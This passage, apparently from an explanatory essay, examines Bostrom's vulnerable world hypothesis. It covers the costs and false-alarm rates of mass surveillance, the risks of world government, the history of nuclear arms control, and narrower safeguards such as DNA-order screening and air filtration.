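The names sound like something from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Bostrom says in a note that this is intentional, to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use such a system.

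### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, just under 1 per cent of world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates.

Economists also measure GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP on that measure is over $200 trillion, which lowers the share to just over 0.5 per cent. Bostrom does not say which measure he used. When his article appeared in 2019, the claim was true at purchasing power parity but not at market exchange rates, where the share was about 1.2 per cent.

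The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost. At that price, a poor country with an average income of $700 a year would have to spend a fifth of its income on surveillance, unless richer countries paid.

Labour used to be the main obstacle to mass surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. At that rate the world would need about 46 million officers. If AI did the first screening and officers reviewed five minutes of each person's life once a month, about 4.6 million would be enough. If they reviewed five minutes every day, the world would need almost 140 million officers, and paying them $20,000 each would cost more than twice the whole budget.

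If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, even the smaller force of 4.6 million officers would probably include four or five such people. Training officers to recognize an attack might also teach them how to carry one out.

Bostrom argues that at $140 a person the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe. It might nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He also thinks people might trust each other more. These savings depend on the system working as intended, which would be hard because so few people are dangerous.

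### False alarms

Suppose that one person in a million is planning an attack. The world then contains about 8,200 plotters. Suppose also that the system flags every one of them, but wrongly flags some innocent people too. The results depend heavily on how often it makes that mistake:

| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged for each plotter | Innocent people flagged worldwide | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
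|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 82 million | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.2 million | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 820,000 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 8,200 | 50% |

A system that correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people therefore still flags about 1,000 of them for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.01 per cent of innocent people. He also imagines governments jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which is close to the same standard.

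The number of innocent people jailed for each plotter caught depends on how common plotters are, which nobody has measured. If that number were a hundred, and each plotter would have killed 100,000 people, surveillance would save 1,000 lives for every person wrongly jailed, and frightened people might understandably accept that. If only one person in 100 million is a plotter, the same error rate means jailing 10,000 innocent people for each one.

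An error rate is also hard to interpret without a time period, because a system that watches people continuously can make mistakes every day. If it wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of innocent people each day, it will flag about 3.6 per cent of them within a year, or nearly 300 million people.

Human review can remove many false alarms. If officers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people they looked at, 1,000 false alarms per plotter would fall to ten. Bostrom's panel of 100 citizens could do even better. If each member had a 3 per cent chance of wrongly voting to investigate, independently of the others, the panel would pass on fewer than one innocent case in a thousand. But review would help least with the innocent recordings that look most suspicious. If a recording misled each member 10 per cent of the time, the panel would pass it on more than half the time.

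Reducing false alarms usually means missing more plotters. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of 8,200 plotters would miss about eight, and civilization could probably survive if each of those destroyed a city. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, even a system that stopped 99.99 per cent would have only a 44 per cent chance of stopping all 8,200. Engineers could measure false alarms by testing the system on ordinary people, but they could not properly measure how many plotters it missed, because nobody would have tried to use the weapon yet.

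Bostrom suggests milder responses to a weak suspicion. Governments could bar suspects from buying certain equipment, or require only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags. On the figures above, tagging 820,000 people would be much less oppressive than imprisoning them or tagging all eight billion people. But a plotter who had never attracted attention would not be on the list.

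### What surveillance can already do

By 2026 AI programs could recognize faces, transcribe speech and describe events in a video, which is much of what the panopticon's software would have to do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI has greatly reduced the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. It adds that an international market in surveillance technology lets governments buy systems they could not build.

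Surveillance software would have to detect preparations for a kind of attack that had never happened and distinguish them from cooking, repairs and ordinary laboratory work. This is much harder than recognizing a face, and no system is publicly known to do it reliably.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* cites China's Social Credit System as an example of AI surveillance that scores people's behaviour. Many specialists on China think this is an exaggeration, because the system is mostly official blacklists and business records. Xinjiang, in western China, is a better example. Documents leaked in 2019 show that a police data system there flagged more than 24,000 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent over 15,000 of them to detention camps, which they called training centres. This resembles the policy Bostrom describes of jailing people on unreliable signs. But no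 city had been destroyed, and the government was also suppressing a minority's religion and culture.

Democracies also use such tools, and the disputes are mostly about accuracy, bias and legal limits. Many American police departments have tried predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Critics object that police records partly reflect where officers chose to look, so the forecasts can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Chicago scored hundreds of thousands of people on their risk of involvement in a shooting, then stopped using the scores in 2019. Researchers had found that an early version did not reduce killings.

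Facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after software wrongly matched him to a video of a shoplifter. Since 2025 European Union law has largely banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but it allows exceptions for serious dangers, such as preventing a terrorist attack. British police have meanwhile expanded their use of the technology.

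### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues against waiting until a Type-1 vulnerability appears before building a panopticon. Building one and making it reliable would take many years, in addition to the time needed to win political support, and the warning might be much shorter. In his example, a leading laboratory publishes a result, and the following week a blogger posts a simple way for anyone to use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or hours to respond. He therefore suggests building the capacity in advance and keeping most of it switched off.

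A standby system carries its own danger, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Its builders may never intend to misuse it, but a later government could establish a dictatorship by switching it on. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could turn on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and very tempting to a leader acting from panic or malice.

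Small yearly risks add up with surveillance as they do with weapons. If a government has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of turning its surveillance system against its own people, the chance of this happening within fifty years is about 22 per cent. If 190 countries each had such a system and the same yearly risk, it would happen in about one of them every year.

The benefit of building a surveillance system early depends on how likely it is to be needed and to work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a Type-1 vulnerability appears within fifty years, a 50 per cent chance that, if one does, it comes with too little warning to build a system then, and a 50 per cent chance that a standby system would work. Building early would prevent devastation in 2.5 per cent of cases. If it also raised the risk of a lasting worldwide tyranny by 5 percentage points, it would be worthwhile only for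 someone who thought devastation more than twice as bad as the tyranny. These numbers are guesses, and someone more worried about easy bioweapons could conclude that building early is worthwhile.

A system built in advance also has to work against an invention its designers have never seen. They could update the software once the method was known, but an update written in a few hours would probably cause many false alarms. The standby argument is therefore stronger for dangers people can partly foresee, such as engineered pathogens, than for complete surprises.

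### Could careful design prevent tyranny?

Bostrom hopes that "structured transparency", which means controlling exactly who can learn what, could reduce the danger. An airport sniffer dog, for example, can show that a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else in it. A surveillance system could use cryptography so that it worked only if several independent bodies gave permission, and so that each official saw only the information needed for a particular decision.

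If five bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing to open the system, and they decided independently, the chance of all five agreeing would be one in 100,000. If one party controlled all five, the chance would still be 10 per cent. Cryptography can enforce a rule that all five must agree, but it cannot keep them independent. A government could also change the rule by law. Requiring more bodies to agree slows the system in an emergency and lets any one of them block a justified request.

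Bostrom acknowledges that people might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, and that flaws might become apparent only after years of normal operation. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other governments to build their own without democratic safeguards.

Nielsen hopes for something similar, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, not a strict mathematical proof, that a system would protect people's liberties while detecting catastrophic threats. He admits that the proposal sounds repellent after the Stasi and the KGB. But he is struck that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, and that companies and intelligence agencies seem to have done less harm with such information than he would have expected.

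He also finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, because this leaves many obvious improvements to try. But if governments have seldom accepted strong oversight of the systems they already run, they may not accept it for a much more powerful one. Apple's restraint may also be due in large part to the fact that it has no police powers and its customers can buy another phone. Neither limit would apply to a compulsory state system.

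Bostrom also argues that starting a careful project in calm times might *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism, because frightened governments would then not need to build something worse in a crisis. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a crisis leads to a rushed system, and that half of such systems end in tyranny. The risk is then 20 per cent, and an early project with a 10 per cent risk would halve it. But if the chance of such a crisis is only 10 per cent, the risk without the early project is 5 per cent, and the project would double it.

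American history gives some reason to doubt that an early system would replace the later one. In 1978, after investigations exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, Congress set up a special court to approve wiretaps. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized wiretapping without that court's approval. Cremer and Kemp point out that Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's powers, 45 days after the attacks.

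They call this habit of governments the "Stomp Reflex". Fear makes it easy to justify emergency powers, and temporary measures often become permanent. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after the researchers accounted for each disaster's severity. The deaths may partly explain the use of the powers, since a government that is losing control of a disaster has more reason to use them. Their nuclear example is harder to dismiss. Fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build up secrecy that weakened democratic control without clearly making the country safer.

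### New harms and new enemies

Besides tyranny, Bostrom mentions that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on everyone, and that people who thought everything they said was on record might become cautious and conventional. Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that anyone who looks for unnoticed benefits of stronger government should look for unnoticed harms too. He cited the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and worried that people would find it very hard to weigh extreme scenarios that favour more government against those that favour less.

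Bostrom's article mentions some of the less familiar harms of surveillance. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people very effectively. Better surveillance might make such governments stronger, and so increase the danger from Type-2a vulnerabilities. He also writes that leaders with these powers might be more or less prone to the foolish decisions that cause Type-0 disasters. Hanson's complaint is fair, because the article gives these possibilities little attention but illustrates the case for surveillance in detail.

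Ćirković suggests that repression might also create more people who want to destroy civilization. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities then send her to forced labour. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance radicalizes more people, which then seems to justify more surveillance.

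A novel is weak evidence, and real cases are mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, was already a militant before Egypt imprisoned and tortured him in the 1980s, but by many accounts he came out more extreme. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, developed in democratic Japan. Even in Liu's novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by extreme environmentalism.

The effect matters less when surveillance works better. If a system stopped 99 per cent of plotters, repression would have to create a hundred times as many plotters for as many to succeed as before. If it stopped only half, doubling the number of plotters would be enough. The effect is a much stronger objection to crude repression that misses many plotters than to Bostrom's imagined panopticon. It would still matter among people the system did not watch, such as exiles and perhaps its own officers.

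### Does Bostrom advocate surveillance?

Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems" to reduce existential threats. They add that an authoritarian state might take over such systems, and that people with different values should be able to debate whether that risk is acceptable. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritical concern with security may lead.

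Bostrom's defenders reply that his argument applies only if the hypothesis is true, which he leaves open, and that he mentions the danger of authoritarian misuse. Ćirković opposes the panopticon but agrees that Hobson and Corry misunderstood this. He reads Bostrom's measures as having totalitarian potential only in proportion to the size of the threat.

Cremer and Kemp had partly anticipated this reply. They argue that nobody should treat Bostrom's argument as a harmless thought experiment, because he chose a policy journal, listed policy implications, and then took the idea to a wide audience through a TED talk, the philosopher Sam Harris's podcast and the magazine *Aeon*. They kept the same description when they republished their paper as a book chapter in 2024.

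Both sides are partly right. Cremer and Kemp's sentence is a poor summary of Bostrom's argument, because it omits the condition on which the argument depends and refers to existential threats, although his threshold for devastation is much lower. But an author who addresses policymakers can expect some of them to act on the vivid part and forget the condition. A passage near the end of Bostrom's article reads like advice, although it is still conditional in form. He asks anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes may be the only way to gain a general ability to stabilize civilization.

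A reader can take the condition seriously and still reject surveillance. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) weighed the costs and benefits of worldwide real-time monitoring and concluded that it is not a good idea as things stand, partly because few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's article is compatible with that conclusion.

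## Is world government needed, and would it work?

Surveillance helps a government control its own people, but in a Type-2a vulnerability the danger comes from governments. Two states with perfect surveillance of their citizens would still have reason to attack each other if a first strike were safe. Tighter control at home would help only against unauthorized attacks. Bostrom cites Ellsberg's claim that, for a significant part of the Cold War, officers several levels below the president had authority to launch American nuclear weapons. Supervising those officers more closely would not have stopped the president from ordering a strike.

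Domestic surveillance might also strengthen a state for war, though Bostrom thinks it might help by making it easier to verify treaties that cut weapons or forbid attack. Without reliable ways to settle disputes between states, he finds a harmful overall effect just as plausible as a helpful one.

Preventive policing suits Type-1 vulnerabilities better, but every state would have to do it. Suppose one release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, and one person in a million would release it. A country of a million people that refused to police the technology would have about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such person, and more such people could move there. Bostrom calls such a country "delinquent", even if it is well governed and refuses because its constitution protects privacy. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it poses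 a far larger risk to everyone else.

Getting every state to agree would be hard. If each of 190 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only 15 per cent. Forcing states that refused to comply could be dangerous, because imposing a surveillance system on a nuclear power would risk nuclear war.

| Type | Does it need preventive policing? | Does it need global governance? |
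|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | No, since nobody intends harm | Only to stop less careful states from using a technology that others have held back |
| Type-1 | Yes | Yes, if any state refuses to police its own people |
| Type-2a | No | Yes |
| Type-2b | Only if the harmful acts are hard to see or to punish afterwards | Yes, if states leave the costly work to others |

### How much power would it need?

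Bostrom wants the world to be able to reliably resolve disputes and coordination problems where failure would devastate civilization. This means preventing wars between great powers, stopping arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulating the development and use of possible black balls, and managing the worst problems of shared resources. His argument does not require a world parliament, global taxes or a single body of law, and states could still disagree about trade, migration and other matters.

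The global institution would have a narrow purpose but need very great power. For the "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom suggests ordering all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. The institution might instead keep some nuclear weapons of its own, in case a state secretly rebuilt its arsenal. He calls the solution "trivial" with effective global governance, but only because "effective" already means that states obey. An institution able to disarm the United States would be the strongest military power on Earth. Almost any serious quarrel between great powers might lead to war, so it could always find a reason to intervene.

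Lewis-Jones describes a disagreement between the scholars Campbell Craig and Daniel Deudney about whether preventing nuclear war requires a world state. Craig thinks it does, and that this state must control all weapons of war. He wants the great powers to create it soon, through compromise, because they could not do so after a nuclear war. Deudney thinks deep, verified cuts in weapons would be enough. He argues that states are far more likely to accept mutual cuts than to give a central body decisive military power.

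Deudney's treaties could count as strong global governance in Bostrom's sense if they held even when a state had powerful reasons to cheat, so a world state is not strictly necessary. Deudney's system would be easier to set up than Craig's, but states could also leave it more easily.

Bostrom notes that a dominant superpower would also be enough for the purposes of the hypothesis, and might impose protection faster than states could negotiate it. He adds that a state with so large an advantage would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance. The United States came closest to that position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Bertrand Russell argued in those years that the West should press the Soviet Union, under threat of war, to accept international control of atomic energy. The American government offered a plan for international control instead of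 threatening war.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He based it on a report by a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The group doubted that inspectors alone could prevent cheating, because the same materials and plants could be used for both power stations and bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and every other dangerous stage of atomic energy production. If a state seized a plant, other countries would recognize the warning and have time to respond.

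Baruch added swift punishment for violators and said that no state should be able to escape it with a Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

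Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to inspection while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to make a bomb in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any real system of control. The United States gave him another reason for distrust by testing two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

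The political scientist Nathan Sears studied these negotiations in his dissertation. According to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the EA Forum, he concluded that such efforts fail when fear of a rival outweighs fear of a danger to everyone. He attributed this to an unstable balance of power, domestic groups with an interest in national security, and leaders' beliefs about threats.

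The Baruch Plan is an imperfect test of what states would do about a black ball. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears's work, examines how states came to adopt nuclear weapons and then depend on them. According to the author's summary on the EA Forum, people at the time disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity's existence. In 1946 there were only a few atomic bombs, and using them all would have killed far less than 15 per cent of the world's population. By the 1960s both superpowers could cause devastation on that scale and knew it, so states no longer had that excuse.

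### What arms control achieved

Nuclear arms control has been most successful at limiting the number of countries with the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, but nine have it today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. According to E-International Relations, fear of a greater risk of nuclear war motivated the treaty. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003.

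The superpowers also cut their arsenals. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, compared with 70,000 in 1986. A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. But many of the cuts came after the Cold War, when both countries had less reason to want the weapons. The agreements began to fail as relations worsened, and the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START has since expired, and no treaty now limits the two countries' strategic weapons.

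Bostrom regards this record as a failure to solve the world's "most obvious collective action problem". Both sides accepted that the danger was real, and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved them money. The United States alone spent about $5.8 trillion on nuclear arms during the Cold War, in 1996 prices. He acknowledges that the weapons may have saved money overall by replacing conventional forces, and that full disarmament might have required limits on those forces too.

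Supporters of deterrence would say that the superpowers kept their nuclear weapons by choice, because a few hidden bombs could be decisive in a disarmed world. Lewis-Jones argues instead that states cling to deterrence because it supports their idea of who they are, even though it endangers their survival. Pride may well matter, but mistrust alone explains a good deal, since a state that disarmed by itself would be at its rival's mercy.

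### Would there be time to negotiate?

People who oppose building stronger institutions now can argue that states will cooperate once a danger is clear. Bostrom doubts they would do so in time. Someone has to explain why an agreement is necessary and answer objections, and then governments have to negotiate the terms and set up institutions to carry them out. A few holdouts or domestic opponents can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

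The treaty banning all nuclear tests, for example, opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States has signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

If states had a 5 per cent chance of reaching agreement in any year, they would have a 64 per cent chance of doing so within twenty years but only a 23 per cent chance within five. Protection could even have to be in place before everyone accepted that the danger existed. This might happen if the evidence left room for denial, or if experts could not explain the danger without revealing how to cause it.

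States can sometimes act much faster. In July 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in ten days to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they had already been discussing a test ban for five years, and the treaty let them continue to develop weapons. This supports Bostrom's advice to use peaceful periods to build better ways of settling international disputes.

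Bostrom accepts that a technology much worse than the bomb might frighten states into a quicker agreement, but he calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A worse technology might also give each state a stronger reason to cheat, as in the safe first strike scenario.

### One government, one point of failure

Bostrom mentions the main dangers of global governance only briefly. An extreme ideology or a special interest group might take over a world government and never allow anyone to try an alternative. A world government would also be more remote from its people than a national one, so they might see it as less legitimate, and it could more easily become rigid or stop serving them.

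Suppose that ten independent powers each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny within a century. The chance that all ten would do so is one in ten billion, while a single world government with the same risk would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny over everyone. But if the ten powers also had a 1 per cent chance of fighting a devastating war each year, the chance of at least one such war within the century would be 63 per cent. On these figures, a world government looks better only if it prevents war, and a civil war over control of its weapons could be just as destructive. Someone who thinks people could recover from a war but not from a permanent tyranny might still prefer the ten powers.

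Competition between states has other benefits that a world government might lose. Columbus, for example, found support in Spain after the king of Portugal refused to pay for his voyage. People can also compare the results of different political systems and leave a bad one. The narrow institution that Bostrom's argument supports could preserve most of these benefits, since countries could have different laws, schools and economic systems without having nuclear weapons, but the danger is that it would not stay narrow. Bostrom also lists possible benefits of global governance, including an end to wars between states, lower military spending and more trade.

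### Power in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry are more concerned about who would hold the power. They argue that "humanity" sounds like a single group with one interest, although people differ greatly in how much of the danger they cause and how much they suffer from it. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilization have often excluded others from it. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also distinguish a threat, which is a direct and looming danger, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a particular threat can end when the threat ends, but there will always be some risk of a dangerous invention.

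Real cases support their suspicion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for now while forbidding them to most others, an arrangement the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called "nuclear apartheid". In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction that endangered the world, but inspectors found no stockpiles. Bostrom's remark about a dominant superpower also shows that the kind of rule Hobson and Corry fear could satisfy his argument.

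Ćirković replies that these critics misread Bostrom, because his measures are in proportion to the threat. That answers the charge that Bostrom wants repression whatever the danger, but not their question of who would decide how large the threat was. But their criticism does not show that the danger is imaginary. People in weak countries could die in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic too, so they have good reason to want protection and a share in controlling it.

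Hobson and Corry were mainly responding to Sears (2020), who proposed in *Existential Security* that governments should make the survival of humankind the aim of security policy. He warned that treating threats to human survival as matters of national security could make them worse. His approach relies on mutual restraint and resilience, and gives responsibility to both states and global institutions. It would therefore require much less of states than a world government would.

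Restraint is easier to arrange when few states have to agree. Sears argued in another paper that only China, Russia and the United States can threaten humanity's survival, judging by nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting an agreement, there would be a 73 per cent chance that all three accepted it. But an agreement among three governments would not stop someone in a fourth country from releasing a pathogen, so this approach suits Type-2a dangers much better than Type-1. The approach also depends on voluntary cooperation, which the Soviet Union and the United States could not achieve in 1946.

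The investor Peter Thiel attacks the case for world government more directly. In a 2023 speech at the Oxford Union, he read out Bostrom's four possible ways of stabilizing the world and presented them as a programme that would lead to a worldwide totalitarian state. In June 2025, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that world government was people's default answer to existential risks and might be worse than the risks. He described the choice in Christian terms as "Antichrist or Armageddon", and suggested that a tyrant could take over the world by constantly talking about catastrophe.

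Thiel's reading of Bostrom is inaccurate. Bostrom offers the four responses as theoretical possibilities, not as a programme to carry out in full. He also argues that effective policing and global governance would make it safe to continue scientific and technological development, whereas Thiel fears that a world government would stop it. But Thiel's warning that fear can help a tyrant gain power does not depend on his religious language, and governments have often used emergencies to gain powers and then kept them. Douthat asked him whether the surveillance and military technology he invests in might serve such a tyrant, and Thiel said he did not think that was what he was doing.

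## What protection is possible without surveillance or world government?

Governments can guard against some dangerous inventions without watching everyone or giving up their independence. Bostrom lists four narrower measures: keeping dangerous information secret, restricting materials and equipment, deterring attackers, and taking more care. He thinks each can help but none would work against every kind of black ball.

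| Measure | Where it helps most | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Type-1 and Type-2a, while few people know the method | Other researchers make the same discovery |
| Restricting materials and equipment | Type-1, if the method needs something rare | The ingredients are already everywhere |
| Deterrence | Anyone with something to lose | Attackers who accept capture or death |
| Caution and risk assessment | Type-0 | Less careful people go ahead anyway, or somebody intends harm |

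### Secrecy since 1945

The United States has gone furthest in trying to keep information about nuclear weapons secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, everything about their design and manufacture is "born secret", meaning it is secret unless officials release it, even if a private citizen worked it out. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet. But Bostrom notes that an inventor who never applies for a patent escapes the order, so the law does little to stop someone who wants to post a dangerous idea online.

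*The Progressive* tested the rule on nuclear secrets in 1979, when it prepared to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A judge stopped publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information. The case delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. The practical harm was probably small, because anyone who wants to build a hydrogen bomb must first be able to build an atomic bomb.

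American agencies also tried to stop researchers from publishing and using strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. They failed, and ordinary phones now use it. In December 2011 a government advisory board asked two journals to publish the bird flu papers without details of how the virus could spread more easily, but it changed its mind a few months later and both papers appeared in 2012. Bostrom points out that even if some editors agree to refuse a dangerous paper, its author can send it to another journal or put it on a personal web page.

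Secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. If 200 people know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent. Secrecy also keeps people from working on a defence against a danger they have never heard of.

For these reasons Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. A stopgap can still be valuable, as the wartime silence about plutonium lasted for years, but a method that any good student could discover and use would stay secret for much less time.

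### Materials, deterrence and caution

Restricting materials has worked best for nuclear weapons, but it would be useless in the "easy nukes" scenario. Bostrom drew a related distinction in 2002 between chemicals that destroy ozone, for which imperfect rules may be enough, and tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, for which a single breach could be fatal.

Restrictions can also affect the wrong people. Tabarrok, who favours faster invention in many fields, argues that a ban on laser enrichment would mostly stop companies that wanted fuel for power stations, while a government such as North Korea's ignored it. Poorly designed rules on biology might also delay vaccines as well as weapons. This is a good argument for aiming rules at a few dangerous steps. It is a weaker argument against having any rules, because some attackers would lack a government's resources and would have to buy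 what they needed from law-abiding companies.

Deterrence protects civilization better when each attack can do only limited damage. Suppose 80,000 people would each set off a small nuclear bomb if they could get away with it, and each bomb would kill 50,000 people, for a total of four billion deaths. If near-certain capture deterred nine out of ten of them, the remaining 8,000 would still kill 400 million people, but that is below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, the same deterrence would make almost no difference, because 8,000 people would still be willing to release it.

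Brewer adds that governments can sometimes bargain with people who threaten destruction to get something else, but not with a cult that wants the destruction itself. Bargaining might also encourage others to make threats, so it would suit long political conflicts better than cases of extortion.

Caution is most useful against hidden risks, as the warning about mirror life showed, but it helps only if others are careful too. If ten laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is 65 per cent. Bostrom would reserve extra caution for cases with extreme global downsides, and he notes that assessing a risk reduces it only if somebody acts on the assessment.

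### Biotechnology as a test case

Biology is a good field for narrow measures because dangerous work still depends on specialist suppliers and equipment. Many laboratories order custom DNA from outside companies. Bostrom suggests keeping DNA synthesis a service provided by a small number of closely monitored companies, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. The companies could compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens and verify the customer's identity.

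Bostrom also proposes better tracking of important materials and equipment, more background checks on laboratory staff, protection for whistleblowers, and licences for amateur biologists. He sees little benefit in amateur biology, and gives glow-in-the-dark house plants as an example. Funding bodies and ethics committees could consider whether a project's results would help a future terrorist, as well as whether the work is safe for staff and test subjects.

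Some protection already exists. Since the 2001 anthrax letters, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess staff with access to them, and federal agencies vet those staff too. But these controls mostly cover samples of organisms, and someone who can order a virus's genes by post may not need a sample.

Governments have been slower to control DNA orders. At the end of 2025 neither the United States, the European Union nor the United Kingdom had a law in force that required every seller to screen them:

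- In 2024 the White House issued a framework that told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screened. It did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.
- The British government published guidance in October 2024, but companies could choose whether to follow it.
- In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. The proposal still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

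All three were still revising their approach, so these rules may have changed since.

Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't. In a test reported in 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in simple ways, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Assembling fragments into a working virus takes skill, but the test suggests that screening was much weaker than it was meant to be.

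Protection also depends on what happens after a supplier refuses an order. Suppose that every supplier catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders but only turns the customer away. An attacker who keeps trying different suppliers would have a 64 per cent chance of success within 20 attempts. If each refusal also had a 50 per cent chance of leading the police to the attacker, the chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 10 per cent. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore do more good than slightly improving the screening software. It would also be far less intrusive than the High-tech Panopticon, since only people who order DNA would come under scrutiny.

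### Can defence close a vulnerability?

Rules on DNA orders are meant to keep weapons away from attackers. Protective technology could instead make the weapons less harmful. Bostrom recommends speeding up work that is mostly protective, such as monitoring outbreaks, strengthening public health services and improving air filters.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a wider programme around this idea in a 2023 essay. He called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic. He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving one government or company control over everyone else. This makes his programme an attractive alternative to a panopticon, at least where good defences are possible.

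Some defences, such as air filters, are appealing because they work without anyone predicting the attack or identifying the attacker. Filters remove particles whatever genes a virus carries. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would pass it to three others. If half of infections happened in public buildings, and filters there prevented 80 per cent of them, each case would infect 1.8 people and the epidemic would still grow. Masks that halved the remaining infections would bring the number down to 0.9, and the epidemic would shrink. The same measures would not stop a virus as contagious as measles, because one case can infect about 15 people who have no immunity, and filters and masks would reduce that only to 4.5.

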